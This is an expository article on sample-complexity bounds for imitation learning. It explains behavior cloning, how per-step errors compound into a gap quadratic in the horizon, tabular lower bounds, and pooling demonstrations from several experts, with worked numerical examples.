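# Finite-sample guarantees for imitation learning: how the performance gap depends on the number and length of demonstrations

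## The learning problem and how its error is measured

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. The program gets recordings of the situations the expert met and the actions the expert took, but no score for how good the outcomes were. The method suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to define, and engineers have applied it to self-driving cars, helicopters, robots and video games. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also treat training a language model to predict the next word as imitation learning, with each word as an action.

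A program trained to imitate an expert rarely matches the expert perfectly. A finite-sample guarantee bounds how much worse the program can be after training on N demonstrations of H steps each. The bound holds for a definite N, such as 50 or 5,000, and not only in the limit of endless data. Much of the research concerns the role of H, because errors can compound over a long run.

### The task and the performance gap

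Researchers model the task as an episodic Markov decision process. In a simple example, one car follows another for 100 time steps. At each step, the state is the following car's distance from the car ahead, rounded to a whole number of metres between 1 and 50, and the following car takes one of two actions, brake or coast. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, the action and the step number (the Markov property). Each step also gives a reward between 0 and 1, for instance 1 when the distance is safe. The run ends after H steps, where H is the horizon (100 in this example).

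A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each state and step. A stochastic policy gives probabilities instead, such as braking with probability 0.7 at 20 metres. Experts can be of either kind. One complete run of the expert, recorded as H state-action pairs without the rewards, is a trajectory or demonstration. The value of a policy π is its expected total reward,

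J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy. The performance gap is J(expert) − J(learner). Papers also call it suboptimality, regret or imitation gap. The expert need not be optimal, so a gap of zero means only "as good as the expert", and a lucky learner can have a negative gap.

A recurring example below uses the car task with H = 100, 50 states, 2 actions, rewards between 0 and 1 per step, and a target gap of 10. If the expert averages 90 points out of a possible 100, the learner must average at least 80. The bounds depend on these sizes, not on the driving setting. Where a bound contains an unspecified constant, the example sets it to one, so the resulting numbers of demonstrations are useful for comparing bounds but a poor guide for planning a real project.

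### Behavior cloning and the kinds of access

The simplest method is behavior cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: each recorded state is an input, and the expert's action is the correct label. In its most common form it picks the policy with the smallest total log loss,

Σᵢ Σₕ log( 1 / π(aᵢₕ | sᵢₕ) ),

where i runs over the N demonstrations and h over the H steps. A policy that gives probability 0.9 to the action the expert took pays 0.11 at that step, and a policy that gives it 0.1 pays 2.30. Minimizing this sum is the same as maximum likelihood, that is, choosing the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. Some analyses count wrong actions instead, at a cost of 1 each.

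Behavior cloning uses nothing but the recordings. Other methods assume more, and Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, separate three situations:

- In offline learning the learner has N recorded runs and no further contact with the expert or the environment.
- In interactive learning there are no recordings at the start. The learner acts in the environment for N runs and may ask what the expert would do in the states it reaches.
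- In learning with known transitions the learner has N recorded runs and also knows the starting distribution and the transition probabilities, as an engineer with an accurate simulator would.

The rewards stay hidden in all of them.

### Why the unit is the trajectory

The steps within a run depend on each other, so 50 demonstrations of 100 steps contain 5,000 state-action pairs but not 5,000 independent samples. Foster and colleagues use an extreme case in one of their proofs, an environment with two states in which every run stays in the state where it began. Suppose the two states are a dry road and an icy road, and 1 run in 100 is icy. The probability that none of the 50 demonstrations contains an icy step is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and in that case the learner has no data on how the expert drives on ice. If the 5,000 pairs were independent draws, the probability of seeing no icy steps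 would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 10²². Recording each run for 1,000 steps instead of 100 would not change the 0.61.

Longer runs do help in some environments. If the road condition changed independently at every step, each step would be a new example, and a single rule used at all steps could be learned from all of them. Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Learning from many trajectories*, found something close to this in linear regression: once there are enough separate trajectories relative to the dimension of the data, the error behaves as if all the examples were independent. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, extended the idea to a broad family of maximum-likelihood problems. Their error bounds shrink with the total number of steps (trajectories times length), provided that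 later steps keep adding information about the unknown parameters. The icy road example doesn't meet this condition, because a dry run provides no information about ice, however long it lasts. These results also concern the recovery of a model's parameters rather than the performance gap.

A numerical experiment from physics shows a middle case. *Learning Hamiltonians from Trajectory Data with Kernel Methods* (2026) kept the total at 400 observations and varied the split, from 400 trajectories with one observation each to 25 trajectories with 16 each. Extra observations along the same trajectory were less useful than observations from new trajectories.

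A guarantee for every environment must also cover the icy road, so N counts trajectories. This choice of unit matters when the expert's time is the main expense. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, instead count the individual states that the expert labels, which changes how offline and interactive methods compare.

### The reward range

The gap is measured in reward, so its size depends on the largest possible total reward of one run, which Foster and colleagues write as R. R equals H if every step can give a reward of up to 1 (dense rewards) and 1 if only final success is rewarded (sparse rewards).

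Papers that choose different values of R can describe the same result in different words. Let c be the difficulty of learning the policy, and suppose that c does not grow with H. A bound of R·c/N is linear in the horizon when R = H and horizon-free when R = 1. A bound of R·H·c/N is quadratic when R = H and linear when R = 1. A bound described as "linear" could therefore be either one, depending on R.

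Rescaling the rewards and the target gap together does not change how many demonstrations either bound requires. Dividing every reward in the recurring example by 100 turns R = 100 with a target gap of 10 into R = 1 with a target gap of 0.1. In both cases, the bound R·c/N requires 10c demonstrations and the bound R·H·c/N requires 1,000c, so the factor of 100 between them is a real difference in the data needed. If H doubles and the target stays at 10% of the available reward, the quadratic bound R·H·c/N requires twice as many demonstrations, while R·c/N still requires 10c.

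### Policy classes, realizability and parameter sharing

No method can learn an arbitrary rule from a few examples, so the learner searches within a policy class Π, a set of candidate policies. For the car, one small class contains the 51 rules of the form "brake whenever the distance is at most k metres", where k is a whole number from 0 to 50.

Realizability is the assumption that the expert's policy belongs to the class. It holds here, for example, if the expert brakes at 20 metres or less. If the expert also brakes between 40 and 45 metres, no single threshold reproduces the policy, and the class is misspecified.

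Parameter sharing means that the policy uses the same parameters at all H steps. For example, a driver may use the same threshold at all 100 steps. Without sharing, the threshold can differ at each step, and the number of candidate policies rises from 51 to 51¹⁰⁰.

Bounds measure a class by log|Π|, the natural logarithm of the number of policies in it. The logarithm appears because data eliminate wrong policies by proportion. If a wrong policy disagrees with a given demonstration with probability 0.1, then N demonstrations all fail to expose it with probability 0.9ᴺ. Roughly seven more demonstrations halve that chance, so a class of twice the size costs a fixed number of extra demonstrations and not twice as many. (Infinite classes, such as neural networks with real-valued weights, need other measures of size that play the same part.)

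| Class for the car example | Number of policies | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, same at every step | 51 | 3.9 |
| A separate threshold at each step | 51¹⁰⁰ | 393 |
| Any action in each state, same at every step | 2⁵⁰ | 34.7 |
| Any action in each state, separately at each step | 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 3,466 |

The last two rows describe the tabular setting, which has finitely many states and actions and assumes no relation between the expert's actions in different states. A larger class makes realizability more plausible, but learning then requires more demonstrations. The class of 2⁵⁰ policies includes the driver with the odd habit at 40 metres, but the logarithm of its size is nearly nine times that of the threshold class. Dropping parameter sharing multiplies the logarithm by H, so the choice of class alone can add a power of the horizon to a bound.

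### Bounds, and how to read them as numbers of demonstrations

An upper bound guarantees that a given algorithm's gap is at most a certain size in every environment that meets the assumptions. A lower bound shows that, for any algorithm, there is some environment where the gap is at least a certain size. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, combine the two in the minimax problem of finding the algorithm with the smallest worst-case gap. That gap, as a function of N, H and the size of the problem, is the minimax rate. The rate is known when an upper and a lower bound agree up to constants. An example on which one method does badly is weaker evidence than a lower bound, since another method may do well on it.

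Guarantees also differ in how they treat bad luck in the recordings. A guarantee in expectation bounds the gap averaged over all the datasets the expert might have produced. An average gap of 10 is compatible with a gap of 0 nine times in ten and a total loss of 100 points the tenth time. A high-probability guarantee rules this out: except with a small probability δ, the gap stays below the bound. Rajaraman and colleagues prove both kinds for behavior cloning of a deterministic expert in the tabular setting. With |S| for the number of states and constants dropped, the average gap is at most

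|S|·H²/N,

and with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

(|S| + √|S|·log(H/δ))·H²/N.

For 50 states, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, requiring the bound to hold with 95% probability over the draw of the dataset raises the factor in front of H²/N from 50 to about 104, which roughly doubles the bound.

A bound on the gap gives a bound on the number of demonstrations needed to reach a target gap ε. If the gap with N demonstrations is at most C/N, then C/ε demonstrations are enough. If, in some environment, every method has a gap of at least c/N, then no method can guarantee a gap of ε with fewer than c/ε demonstrations. With C = 1,000 and the target of 10, 100 demonstrations are enough, and halving the target to 5 doubles this to 200.

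Some bounds fall only as C/√N, so N must be at least (C/ε)². With the same C and target, that requires 10,000 demonstrations, and halving the target quadruples the number. Both rates occur in imitation learning. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) gives the standard rates under dense rewards and realizability as H·log|Π|/N for deterministic experts and H·√(log|Π|/N) for stochastic ones. At realistic sample sizes, constants can matter as much as rates, and the main bound of Foster and colleagues for deterministic experts includes a factor of 8.

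### Two distances between distributions

The difference between 1/N and 1/√N comes from how one measures the distance between the learner's behavior and the expert's. Total variation distance is half the sum of |p − q| over all outcomes, where p and q are the probabilities that the two distributions give to an outcome. It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. Since the total reward of a run lies between 0 and R, the performance gap is at most R times the total variation distance between the expert's trajectories and the learner's.

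The squared Hellinger distance between distributions p and q is the sum of (√p − √q)² over outcomes, or the corresponding integral for continuous outcomes, and lies between 0 and 2. Some papers, such as *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021), include a factor of ½, so their values must be doubled to match this definition. For a finite, realizable class Π, Foster and Rakhlin show that maximum likelihood reduces the expected squared Hellinger distance to the order of log|Π|/N.

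A choice between braking and coasting shows how the two distances relate.

| Expert (brake, coast) | Learner (brake, coast) | Total variation | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.0 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.103 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.010 |

The squared Hellinger distance is at least the square of the total variation distance and at most twice the total variation distance. It is near the upper bound for the deterministic expert in the table and near the lower bound for the coin-flipping expert. Once enough data have brought the squared Hellinger distance down to 0.01, the total variation distance for the deterministic expert is also about 0.01 and keeps falling like 1/N, while for the coin-flipping expert it can still be 0.1 and falls only like 1/√N.

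## How per-step mistakes become a gap quadratic in the horizon

Behavior cloning trains a policy on the states the expert visited, but the trained policy must act in the states its own actions lead to. In the car example, one wrong decision to coast can bring the car closer to the car ahead than the expert ever drove. The recordings contain no example of the correct action at that distance, so another mistake becomes more likely. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for the mismatch between training and use, and "error compounding" for the way the damage grows over a run.

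Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if a policy picks the wrong action with average probability ε in the expert's states, its performance gap is at most H²ε. Their argument is a reduction, a proof that a good solution to one problem (here, ordinary classification) gives a good solution to another (imitation learning).

### From an error rate to a performance gap

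Suppose the expert is deterministic. Let ε_t be the probability that the learner's action at step t differs from the expert's, when the state at step t comes from one of the expert's runs. The error rate ε is the average of ε₁, …, ε_H. An engineer can estimate ε by holding out some demonstrations from training and measuring the fraction of wrong actions on them.

Now imagine two copies of the car, one driven by the expert and one by the learner. They start at the same distance, and chance events affect both in the same way for as long as they take the same actions. Until the learner's first mistake the two cars are always in the same state. The first mistake therefore happens in a state on the expert's path, where ε_t applies. The bound then takes three steps:

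1. The probability that the learner has made a mistake by step t is at most ε₁ + … + ε_t, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances (the union bound).
2. Before the first mistake both cars earn the same reward. From then on the learner loses at most 1 point per step, so its expected loss at step t is also at most ε₁ + … + ε_t.
3. In the sum of these losses over all steps, ε₁ appears H times, ε₂ appears H − 1 times, and so on:

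J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ H·ε₁ + (H−1)·ε₂ + … + ε_H ≤ H·(ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H²ε.

One factor of H appears because the first mistake can happen at any of H steps, and the other because that mistake can lose up to H points. If actions had no effect on later states, each mistake would lose at most 1 point, and the gap would be at most Hε.

Syed and Schapire, in *A Reduction from Apprenticeship Learning to Classification*, reached the same bound at about the same time by dividing whole runs into good ones, where the learner would have agreed with the expert at every state, and bad ones, where it would not. Each good run is equally likely under both policies. By the union bound, at most a fraction Hε of the expert's runs are bad, and a bad run loses at most the reward range R. The gap is therefore at most R·H·ε, which equals H²ε for dense rewards (R = H) and only Hε when the only reward is a single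 point at the end (R = 1).

For the recurring example with H = 100, two error rates give very different guarantees:

| Error rate ε | Expected mistakes along one expert run | Bound H²ε | Expected loss if each step is equally risky and a mistake forfeits all remaining points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 10 | 4.9 |

The bound guarantees nothing for a policy that is right 99% of the time, because it allows a gap of 100 points and no policy can lose more than that in a run. Guaranteeing the target gap of 10 takes 99.9% accuracy. The last column follows an informal calculation by Rajaraman and colleagues, in which the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and loses the remaining H − t + 1 points. At ε = 0.001, the bound is about twice that loss because it treats every mistake as if it had happened at the first step.

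The reduction extends to stochastic experts if the total variation distance between the expert's and learner's action distributions replaces the error probability. Rajaraman and colleagues show that this version is loose, because that distance shrinks slowly as data accumulate.

### How the error rate depends on the number of demonstrations

The reduction takes ε as given and does not involve N. Bounding ε in terms of the number of demonstrations N requires a separate argument from classification theory.

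Suppose the policy class Π is finite and contains the expert's policy. Then at least one policy in Π matches every recorded action, and behavior cloning returns one that does. However, it may return a bad policy that matches the recordings by luck.

Take any policy in the class with an error rate of at least ε. It must disagree with the expert somewhere in at least a fraction ε of the expert's runs, since even a run in which it is wrong at every step contributes no more than 1 to the average. The N recorded runs are independent, so the probability that none of them exposes this policy is at most (1−ε)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−εN). There are at most |Π| such policies, and the probability that any of them survives is at most |Π|·e^(−εN). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that behavior cloning returns satisfies

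ε ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / N.

The horizon is absent because the extra steps in a longer run may never include the situations where a wrong policy makes mistakes, as in the icy road example.

A version of that road with more kinds of bad weather gives an error rate to compare with the bound. Suppose that there are ten rare road conditions, each occurring in 1 run out of 100 and lasting for the whole run. In each condition the expert either always brakes or always coasts, and the learner has no way to know which without seeing it. The class contains 2¹⁰ policies, with a logarithm of 6.9. With 100 demonstrations, each condition has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. A learner that has to guess is wrong half the time, averaged over the possible experts. Its expected error rate is then

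10 × 0.01 × 0.37 × 0.5 ≈ 0.018,

compared with log|Π|/N = 0.069.

When a policy uses a different rule at every step, the argument applies to each step separately. Syed and Schapire point out that the pairs recorded at a fixed step are independent across demonstrations, so each step is its own classification problem with N examples. The relevant class is the set of rules for a single step, and requiring the bound to hold at all H steps adds only log H to the logarithm. For braking thresholds with H = 100 and δ = 0.05, the numerator rises from log(51/0.05) = 6.9 to log(51 × 100/0.05) = 11.5.

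Substituting the classification bound into the reduction, and dropping δ, gives

J(expert) − J(learner) ≲ R·H·log|Π| / N,

where ≲ means "at most, up to constants and minor logarithmic terms" and Π is the one-step class if the rules differ between steps. In the recurring example, a gap of 10 requires ε = 0.001. For the 51 thresholds that means about 3,900 demonstrations, or 390,000 recorded steps to choose among 51 rules. For the class that allows any action in each of the 50 states, with the same rule at every step, it means about 34,700.

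Those numbers look too high for such a simple task. Either the task is harder than it looks or some step in the derivation is loose.

### What it means for each bound to be tight

A bound is tight if some case comes close to reaching it. Both inequalities pass this test, but on different cases.

The course notes *Imitation Learning* (Vodrahalli, 2017) describe a game with two buttons, 0 and 1. At each step the player sees a picture of a 0 or a 1. On the first step, the correct button is the one in the picture. After that, the correct button matches the picture if the previous correct button was 0, and is the opposite if it was 1. The expert never errs, so in the recordings the previous press is always the previous correct button, and a learner can succeed by using that press along with the picture. When the learner plays alone, one mistake makes its later answers wrong until a second mistake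 cancels it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula by Kääriäinen that fits this kind of game. If the learner slips with probability ε at each step, its expected number of mistakes is

H/2 − (1 − (1−2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

With ε = 0.001, this comes to 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the number of mistakes. On the expert's recordings, where the previous press is always correct, the average would be only 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200.

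Ross and Bagnell's example reaches the bound exactly. Ross and colleagues state the result in costs instead of rewards. If the expert's expected total cost is C, the learner's is (1 − εH)·C + H²ε, so the gap is H²ε when C = 0. The gap is also H²ε in a version of the car task where every run starts at 20 metres, nothing is random, and coasting at the first step loses all 100 points. A policy that coasts at that step one time in ten, and otherwise copies the expert, has an error rate of 0.1/100 = 0.001 and a gap of 10.

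These examples rule out any general improvement of the reduction, such as a bound of the form H^(3/2)·ε that holds for every environment and policy. The classification bound is also tight up to a constant, because no learner can get the average error rate far below log|Π|/N in the environment with ten rare road conditions.

Combining the two inequalities can give a loose bound even though each can be tight, because they are tight in different cases. The reduction is exact when a bad run contains a single mistake on the expert's path and that mistake loses all the reward. The classification bound is nearly exact when a wrong policy is wrong at every step of any run where it makes a mistake. In the example with ten road conditions, an error rate of 0.018 means that 1.8% of runs go badly, so the average loss is at most 1.8 points. The reduction turns the same error rate into a bound of about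 180 points, which is more than the total reward available.

### Why the bound does not show that the demonstrations are necessary

The bound R·H·log|Π|/N guarantees that a certain number of demonstrations is enough, but it does not show that this many are required. The reduction behind it cannot be improved, but this tightness concerns only the relation between ε and the gap. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) notes that the sample size N does not appear in the reduction.

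Only a lower bound in terms of N that holds for every algorithm would show how much data is required. Ross and Bagnell's example instead assumes a policy with error rate ε and computes the resulting performance gap. It does not establish whether any sensible use of the data would produce that policy.

Rajaraman and colleagues observed in 2020 that behavior cloning has a gap of exactly zero in this example after a single demonstration. In the car version, every run of the expert is identical, so one recording contains the correct action for every state the learner will meet if it copies the expert. A policy that coasts at the start one time in ten disagrees with the recording, so behavior cloning would reject it in favour of one that always brakes.

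The button game has the same weakness when used as evidence about the effect of data. If the pictures are random, a demonstration of 100 steps almost certainly contains all four combinations of picture and previous press. That is enough to determine the whole rule for a learner that applies one rule at every step. Such a learner should not make mistakes with probability 0.001, or any other positive probability, unless its policy class cannot express the rule or its training fails to find it.

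Ross and Bagnell used the quadratic bound to motivate two algorithms that train over repeated interaction with the environment, and Ross and colleagues used it to motivate DAgger, in which the expert supplies the correct action in states that the learner reaches. A better guarantee in terms of ε makes an algorithm attractive, but comparing two upper bounds cannot establish that behavior cloning needs more demonstrations, because its true gap may be far below its bound.

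The H² in the reduction could therefore be unavoidable when learning from recordings, a weakness of behavior cloning that another algorithm avoids, or an artifact of the analysis. To separate these possibilities, we need to know whether any algorithm can do better with the same N demonstrations. That takes a lower bound that covers every algorithm, such as the one Rajaraman and colleagues proved for the tabular setting.

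## The tabular setting: what any learner must pay for unseen states

In the tabular setting, the worst-case performance gap grows quadratically with the horizon. Behavior cloning of a deterministic expert has an average gap of at most order |S|H²/N. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order, so this is the minimax rate, capped at H, the most any policy can lose in a run.

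The upper and lower bounds both rest on the same fact. A learner can find out what the expert does at 20 metres at step 40 only from a demonstration in which the car is at 20 metres at that same step.

### Behavior cloning and the missing mass

If the expert is deterministic, one visit to a state at step t reveals the expert's action there at that step. A policy trained by behavior cloning therefore matches the expert in every state that appears at step t of at least one demonstration. Its error rate at step t is at most the total probability, under the expert, of the states that no demonstration visits at that step. Statisticians call this the missing mass.

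Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step t with probability p. The N demonstrations are independent, so all of them miss the state with probability (1−p)ᴺ, and the state adds p(1−p)ᴺ to the expected missing mass. A common state adds almost nothing because some demonstration almost certainly contains it. A very rare state also adds little, because the learner seldom meets it. With N = 1,000, a state of probability 0.02 adds about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ and a state of probability 0.00001 adds about 0.00001, while a state of probability 0.001 adds 0.00037. The worst case is close to p = 1/N, and since 1 − p ≤ e^(−p),

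p(1−p)ᴺ ≤ p·e^(−pN) ≤ 1/(eN).

Summing over the states shows that the expected missing mass at any step is at most |S|/(eN). Rajaraman and colleagues use the slightly larger constant 4/9 in place of 1/e, and a reviewer of the paper by Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that 1/e also works. The H² reduction then turns the error rate into a bound on the gap:

J(expert) − E[J(learner)] ≤ |S|H²/(eN).

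The error rate from the missing-mass argument does not depend on the number of actions. With the 50 states of the recurring example, it is 18.4/N for either 2 or 200 actions. The classification argument based on log|Π| gives about 34.7/N for 2 actions and 265/N for 200.

Recording the expert's actions greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed for a guarantee. Rajaraman and colleagues compare their bound, |S|H²/N, with one for FAIL, an algorithm by Sun and colleagues (2019) that learns from the expert's states alone. FAIL's bound is of order √(|S||A|H⁵/N), where |A| is the number of actions. In the recurring example, guaranteeing a gap of 10 takes ten billion demonstrations under FAIL's bound and 50,000 under theirs. The comparison is loose because FAIL solves a harder problem and its bound may not be tight.

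For the high-probability version of the bound, Rajaraman and colleagues use a known inequality under which the missing mass rarely lies far above its mean. They apply it at each of the H steps with a failure probability of δ/H. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate averaged over the steps is then at most

4|S|/(9N) + 3√|S|·log(H/δ)/N,

and multiplying by H² bounds the gap. For 50 states, H = 100 and δ = 0.05, the two numerators are 22 and 161, so a gap of 10 with 95% confidence takes about 183,000 demonstrations. Most of that comes from the second term. It grows only with √|S|, and for 5,000 states it is already the smaller of the two.

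For any fixed environment, the bound on the missing mass becomes very loose as demonstrations accumulate. If the expert is equally likely to be in each of 50 states, the expected missing mass after 50 demonstrations is 0.364, just under the bound of 0.368. After 500 demonstrations, the expected missing mass is about 0.00004, but the bound is still 0.037. A lower bound of order 1/N therefore needs an environment that changes with N, so that its rare states become rarer as N grows.

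### An environment where every learner must guess

The hard environment of Rajaraman and colleagues is easiest to picture as a quiz that ends with the first wrong answer. It has H rounds, and in each round the player sees one question and gives one of |A| answers. With 50 states, the quiz works as follows:

- There are 48 rare questions, and each comes up with probability 1/(N+1) in every round.
- One common question comes up the rest of the time.
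- The remaining state is elimination. A player who enters it stays there and earns nothing, whatever they do.
- A correct answer earns 1 point and leads to a fresh question in the next round, with the same probabilities as before.
- A wrong answer earns nothing and leads to elimination.

Before the first run, the correct answer to each question is drawn at random, separately for each round. Knowing the answer to question 17 in round 3 therefore doesn't help a learner answer question 17 in round 4. The expert knows every correct answer and always scores H.

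Now consider a learner with N demonstrations that meets question 17 in round 3, where no demonstration contains it. The recordings are equally likely under every answer key that agrees with them, so each answer is still correct with probability 1/|A|. This holds for any method of learning, including one designed by somebody who knows the rules of the quiz but not the key. (Exact knowledge of the transition probabilities would be different, because only the correct answer leads to a fresh question.)

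How often does this happen? The expected missing mass in each round is

m = (|S|−2)/(N+1) × (1 − 1/(N+1))ᴺ ≥ (|S|−2)/(e(N+1)).

The best any learner can do is to copy the expert on the questions it has seen and guess on the others. With two answers, it is eliminated in a given round with probability q = m/2. Questions in different rounds are independent, so it survives t rounds with probability (1−q)ᵗ, and its average gap is

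H − [(1−q) + (1−q)² + … + (1−q)ᴴ] ≈ q·H(H+1)/2,

where the approximation holds when qH is small. Since q is about |S|/(2eN), the gap is about |S|H²/(4eN).

This is an average over random answer keys. At least one key must give a gap no smaller than the average, so for every learner there is an environment and a deterministic expert on which it does this badly. Rajaraman and colleagues reach the same order with a slightly cruder argument, bounding the probability of meeting an unseen question in the first half of the run and multiplying it by the H/2 points that can still be lost.

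The quiz settles the doubt about combining the two inequalities behind the quadratic bound, because both are tight on it up to constants, whereas earlier each was tight only on a different example. Unseen questions are scattered over the rounds, so a typical bad run contains a single unseen question, and answering it wrong forfeits everything that remains.

### Why questions to the expert do not help here

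Rajaraman and colleagues show that in the quiz, interactive methods such as DAgger make no difference to the H², even though it comes from states missing from the recordings.

Suppose the learner plays N practice runs and may ask the expert for the correct answer to every question it sees. If it gives that answer, the run continues as a demonstration would, but any other answer eliminates it from the run, so it sees no more questions there. The learner therefore gets the most information by following the expert throughout, which yields N ordinary demonstrations. In the proof, at most N practice runs are still active in a given round, so a rare question is absent from that round with probability at least (1 − 1/(N+1))ᴺ, as before.

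DAgger and its relatives therefore cannot beat behavior cloning in the worst case over all tabular environments. The result doesn't settle how they compare on ordinary tasks, and Rajaraman and colleagues think it plausible that interactive methods do better in practice. A second reviewer asked for concrete assumptions that would separate DAgger from behavior cloning, and still wanted them after the authors replied. One such assumption may be that the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, a property that later analyses measure as recoverability. In the quiz, the expert can't make up for a wrong answer even by taking over at once, whereas a driver who brakes too late can often still recover.

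### What the constants do to the recurring example

In the recurring example, setting |S|H²/N to 10 and the unknown constant to one gives N = 50,000. The quiz is simple enough to show how much the choice of constant matters.

At N = 50,000, each rare question has probability 1/50,001, and the expected missing mass is 48/(e × 50,001), or about 0.00035 per round. With two possible answers per question, the learner is eliminated with probability 0.00018 per round. Over 100 rounds, its average gap is 0.89 points rather than 10.

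H(H+1)/2 can also replace H² in the upper bound, because the bound on the missing mass holds at each step separately and a mistake at step t loses at most the H − t + 1 points still available. A learner that picks at random between the two actions in unseen states is right half the time, which halves this new bound.

| Calculation for N = 50,000 | Gap |
|---|---|
| Rate &#124;S&#124;H²/N with the constant set to one | 10 |
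| Missing mass and H² reduction, &#124;S&#124;H²/(eN) | 3.7 |
| Same argument with remaining points only and random guesses | 0.93 |
| Actual gap of the best possible learner in the quiz | 0.89 |
| Lower bound with the constants in the published proof | 0.44 |

The third and fourth rows show that, for this problem size, the smallest average gap any algorithm can guarantee with 50,000 demonstrations is between 0.89 and 0.93. The same calculation in reverse shows that about 4,600 demonstrations are always enough for an average gap of 10, and that no algorithm can guarantee that gap with fewer than about 4,200. The figure of 50,000 is therefore roughly eleven times the number needed for that gap.

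The gap grows with H as before. In the quiz, doubling the horizon to 200 nearly quadruples the gap, as long as the chance of elimination over a whole run stays small.

### Demonstrations from several experts

So far, all the demonstrations have come from one expert. Real datasets often combine several experts, who may disagree in some states but act alike in most others. Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) asked in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* how much of this data a learner can share across experts.

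They study experts who weigh several objectives differently, such as a fast driver and a cautious one. Each expert is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Unlike in the set-up above, runs have no fixed end, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so 1/(1−γ) takes the place of H. Each sample is also a single state-action pair, independent of the others, instead of a whole trajectory.

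Training one policy on the combined demonstrations of experts with different objectives can fail no matter how much data there is. The proof uses a single state with three actions. Action 1 scores 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, action 2 scores the reverse, and action 3 scores 5/6 on both. One expert always takes action 1 and the other always takes action 2, and both are Pareto-optimal. Behavior cloning on an equal mixture of their demonstrations takes actions 1 and 2 half the time each, so it averages 1/2 on both objectives, which is 1/3 less per step than action 3 would score on each.

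Cloning each expert separately avoids this, but each expert must then supply enough data to cover all the states. The algorithm of Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, called MA-BC, takes a middle course. It sets aside every state in which the recordings show two experts acting differently, pools the data from all the other states, and clones each expert from that pool together with the expert's own data. For expert number ℓ, the average gap on every objective is at most

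C·|common states| / (e(1−γ)²N) + |disputed states| / (e(1−γ)²N_ℓ),

where N is the number of samples from all experts together and N_ℓ the number from expert ℓ. A state is common if all the experts truly act alike there, and disputed otherwise.

Each term is a missing mass. A common state is missing only if no expert's data contain it, so its contribution falls as N grows. A disputed state is missing whenever expert ℓ's own data lack it. If only another expert visited that state, the data contain no conflict there and the algorithm may copy the wrong action, but the second term already counts this as an error.

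The coefficient C measures overlap as the largest ratio, over the common states, of expert ℓ's visit frequency to the state's frequency in the pooled data. If the experts all visit the common states with the same frequencies, C = 1. If the other experts never visit one of the common states that expert ℓ visits, C rises to N/N_ℓ. The first term then depends on N_ℓ alone, and the bound is no better than the one for separate cloning.

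Suppose 5 of the 50 states are disputed, 1/(1−γ) = 100, the target gap is 10, and each expert provides the same number of samples.

| Data used to clone each expert | Samples needed per expert |
|---|---|
| Own data only | 18,400 |
| Pooled, 2 experts, C = 1 | 10,100 |
| Pooled, 10 experts, C = 1 | 3,500 |
| Pooled, 2 experts, C = 2 (no overlap in some common state) | 18,400 |

The requirement cannot fall below about 1,800 samples per expert, however many experts join, because the 5 disputed states alone require that many. These figures count single state-action pairs, so they are not comparable with the numbers of trajectories above. A quadratic factor appears, even though each expert here uses the same rule at every step, because each sample contains one step of a run rather than a hundred.

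Sheebaelhamd and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can improve on either term by more than a constant factor. For the proof, they build a hard environment from several copies of the quiz. From a starting state, each of two experts enters either a common quiz or a private one. Both experts' demonstrations reveal answers in the common quiz, but only an expert's own demonstrations reveal answers in that expert's private quiz. The result covers algorithms that return one policy for each expert. Without that condition, an algorithm could learn one Pareto-optimal policy well and return it for every expert.

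In experiments on three small benchmark environments, with 100 trials each, separate cloning and MA-BC both approached the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes as the data grew, and MA-BC needed fewer samples. The policy trained on all the data never approached that set. In the two environments that allowed a test of the overlap coefficient, the experts' paths crossed more often when the starting state was more random, and the advantage of MA-BC widened, as the bound predicts.

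### Whether a count of states is informative

The most critical of the four public reviews objected that demonstrations in a high-dimensional problem will always miss some state, so a characterization by the number of states, |S|, is "weakly informative". The reviewer expected errors to occur close to the expert's path and wanted worst-case results for the limited shifts that are likely in practice. The reviewer kept the same score after the rebuttal.

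The arithmetic supports the reviewer. If the car's state consisted of four measurements, each rounded to one of 50 values, there would be 6.25 million states. Even with the sharper constants, the tabular guarantee would require about 580 million demonstrations for a gap of 10. Nobody trains a driving policy on that basis, because it is sensible to assume that the right action at 20.1 metres is probably also right at 20.2.

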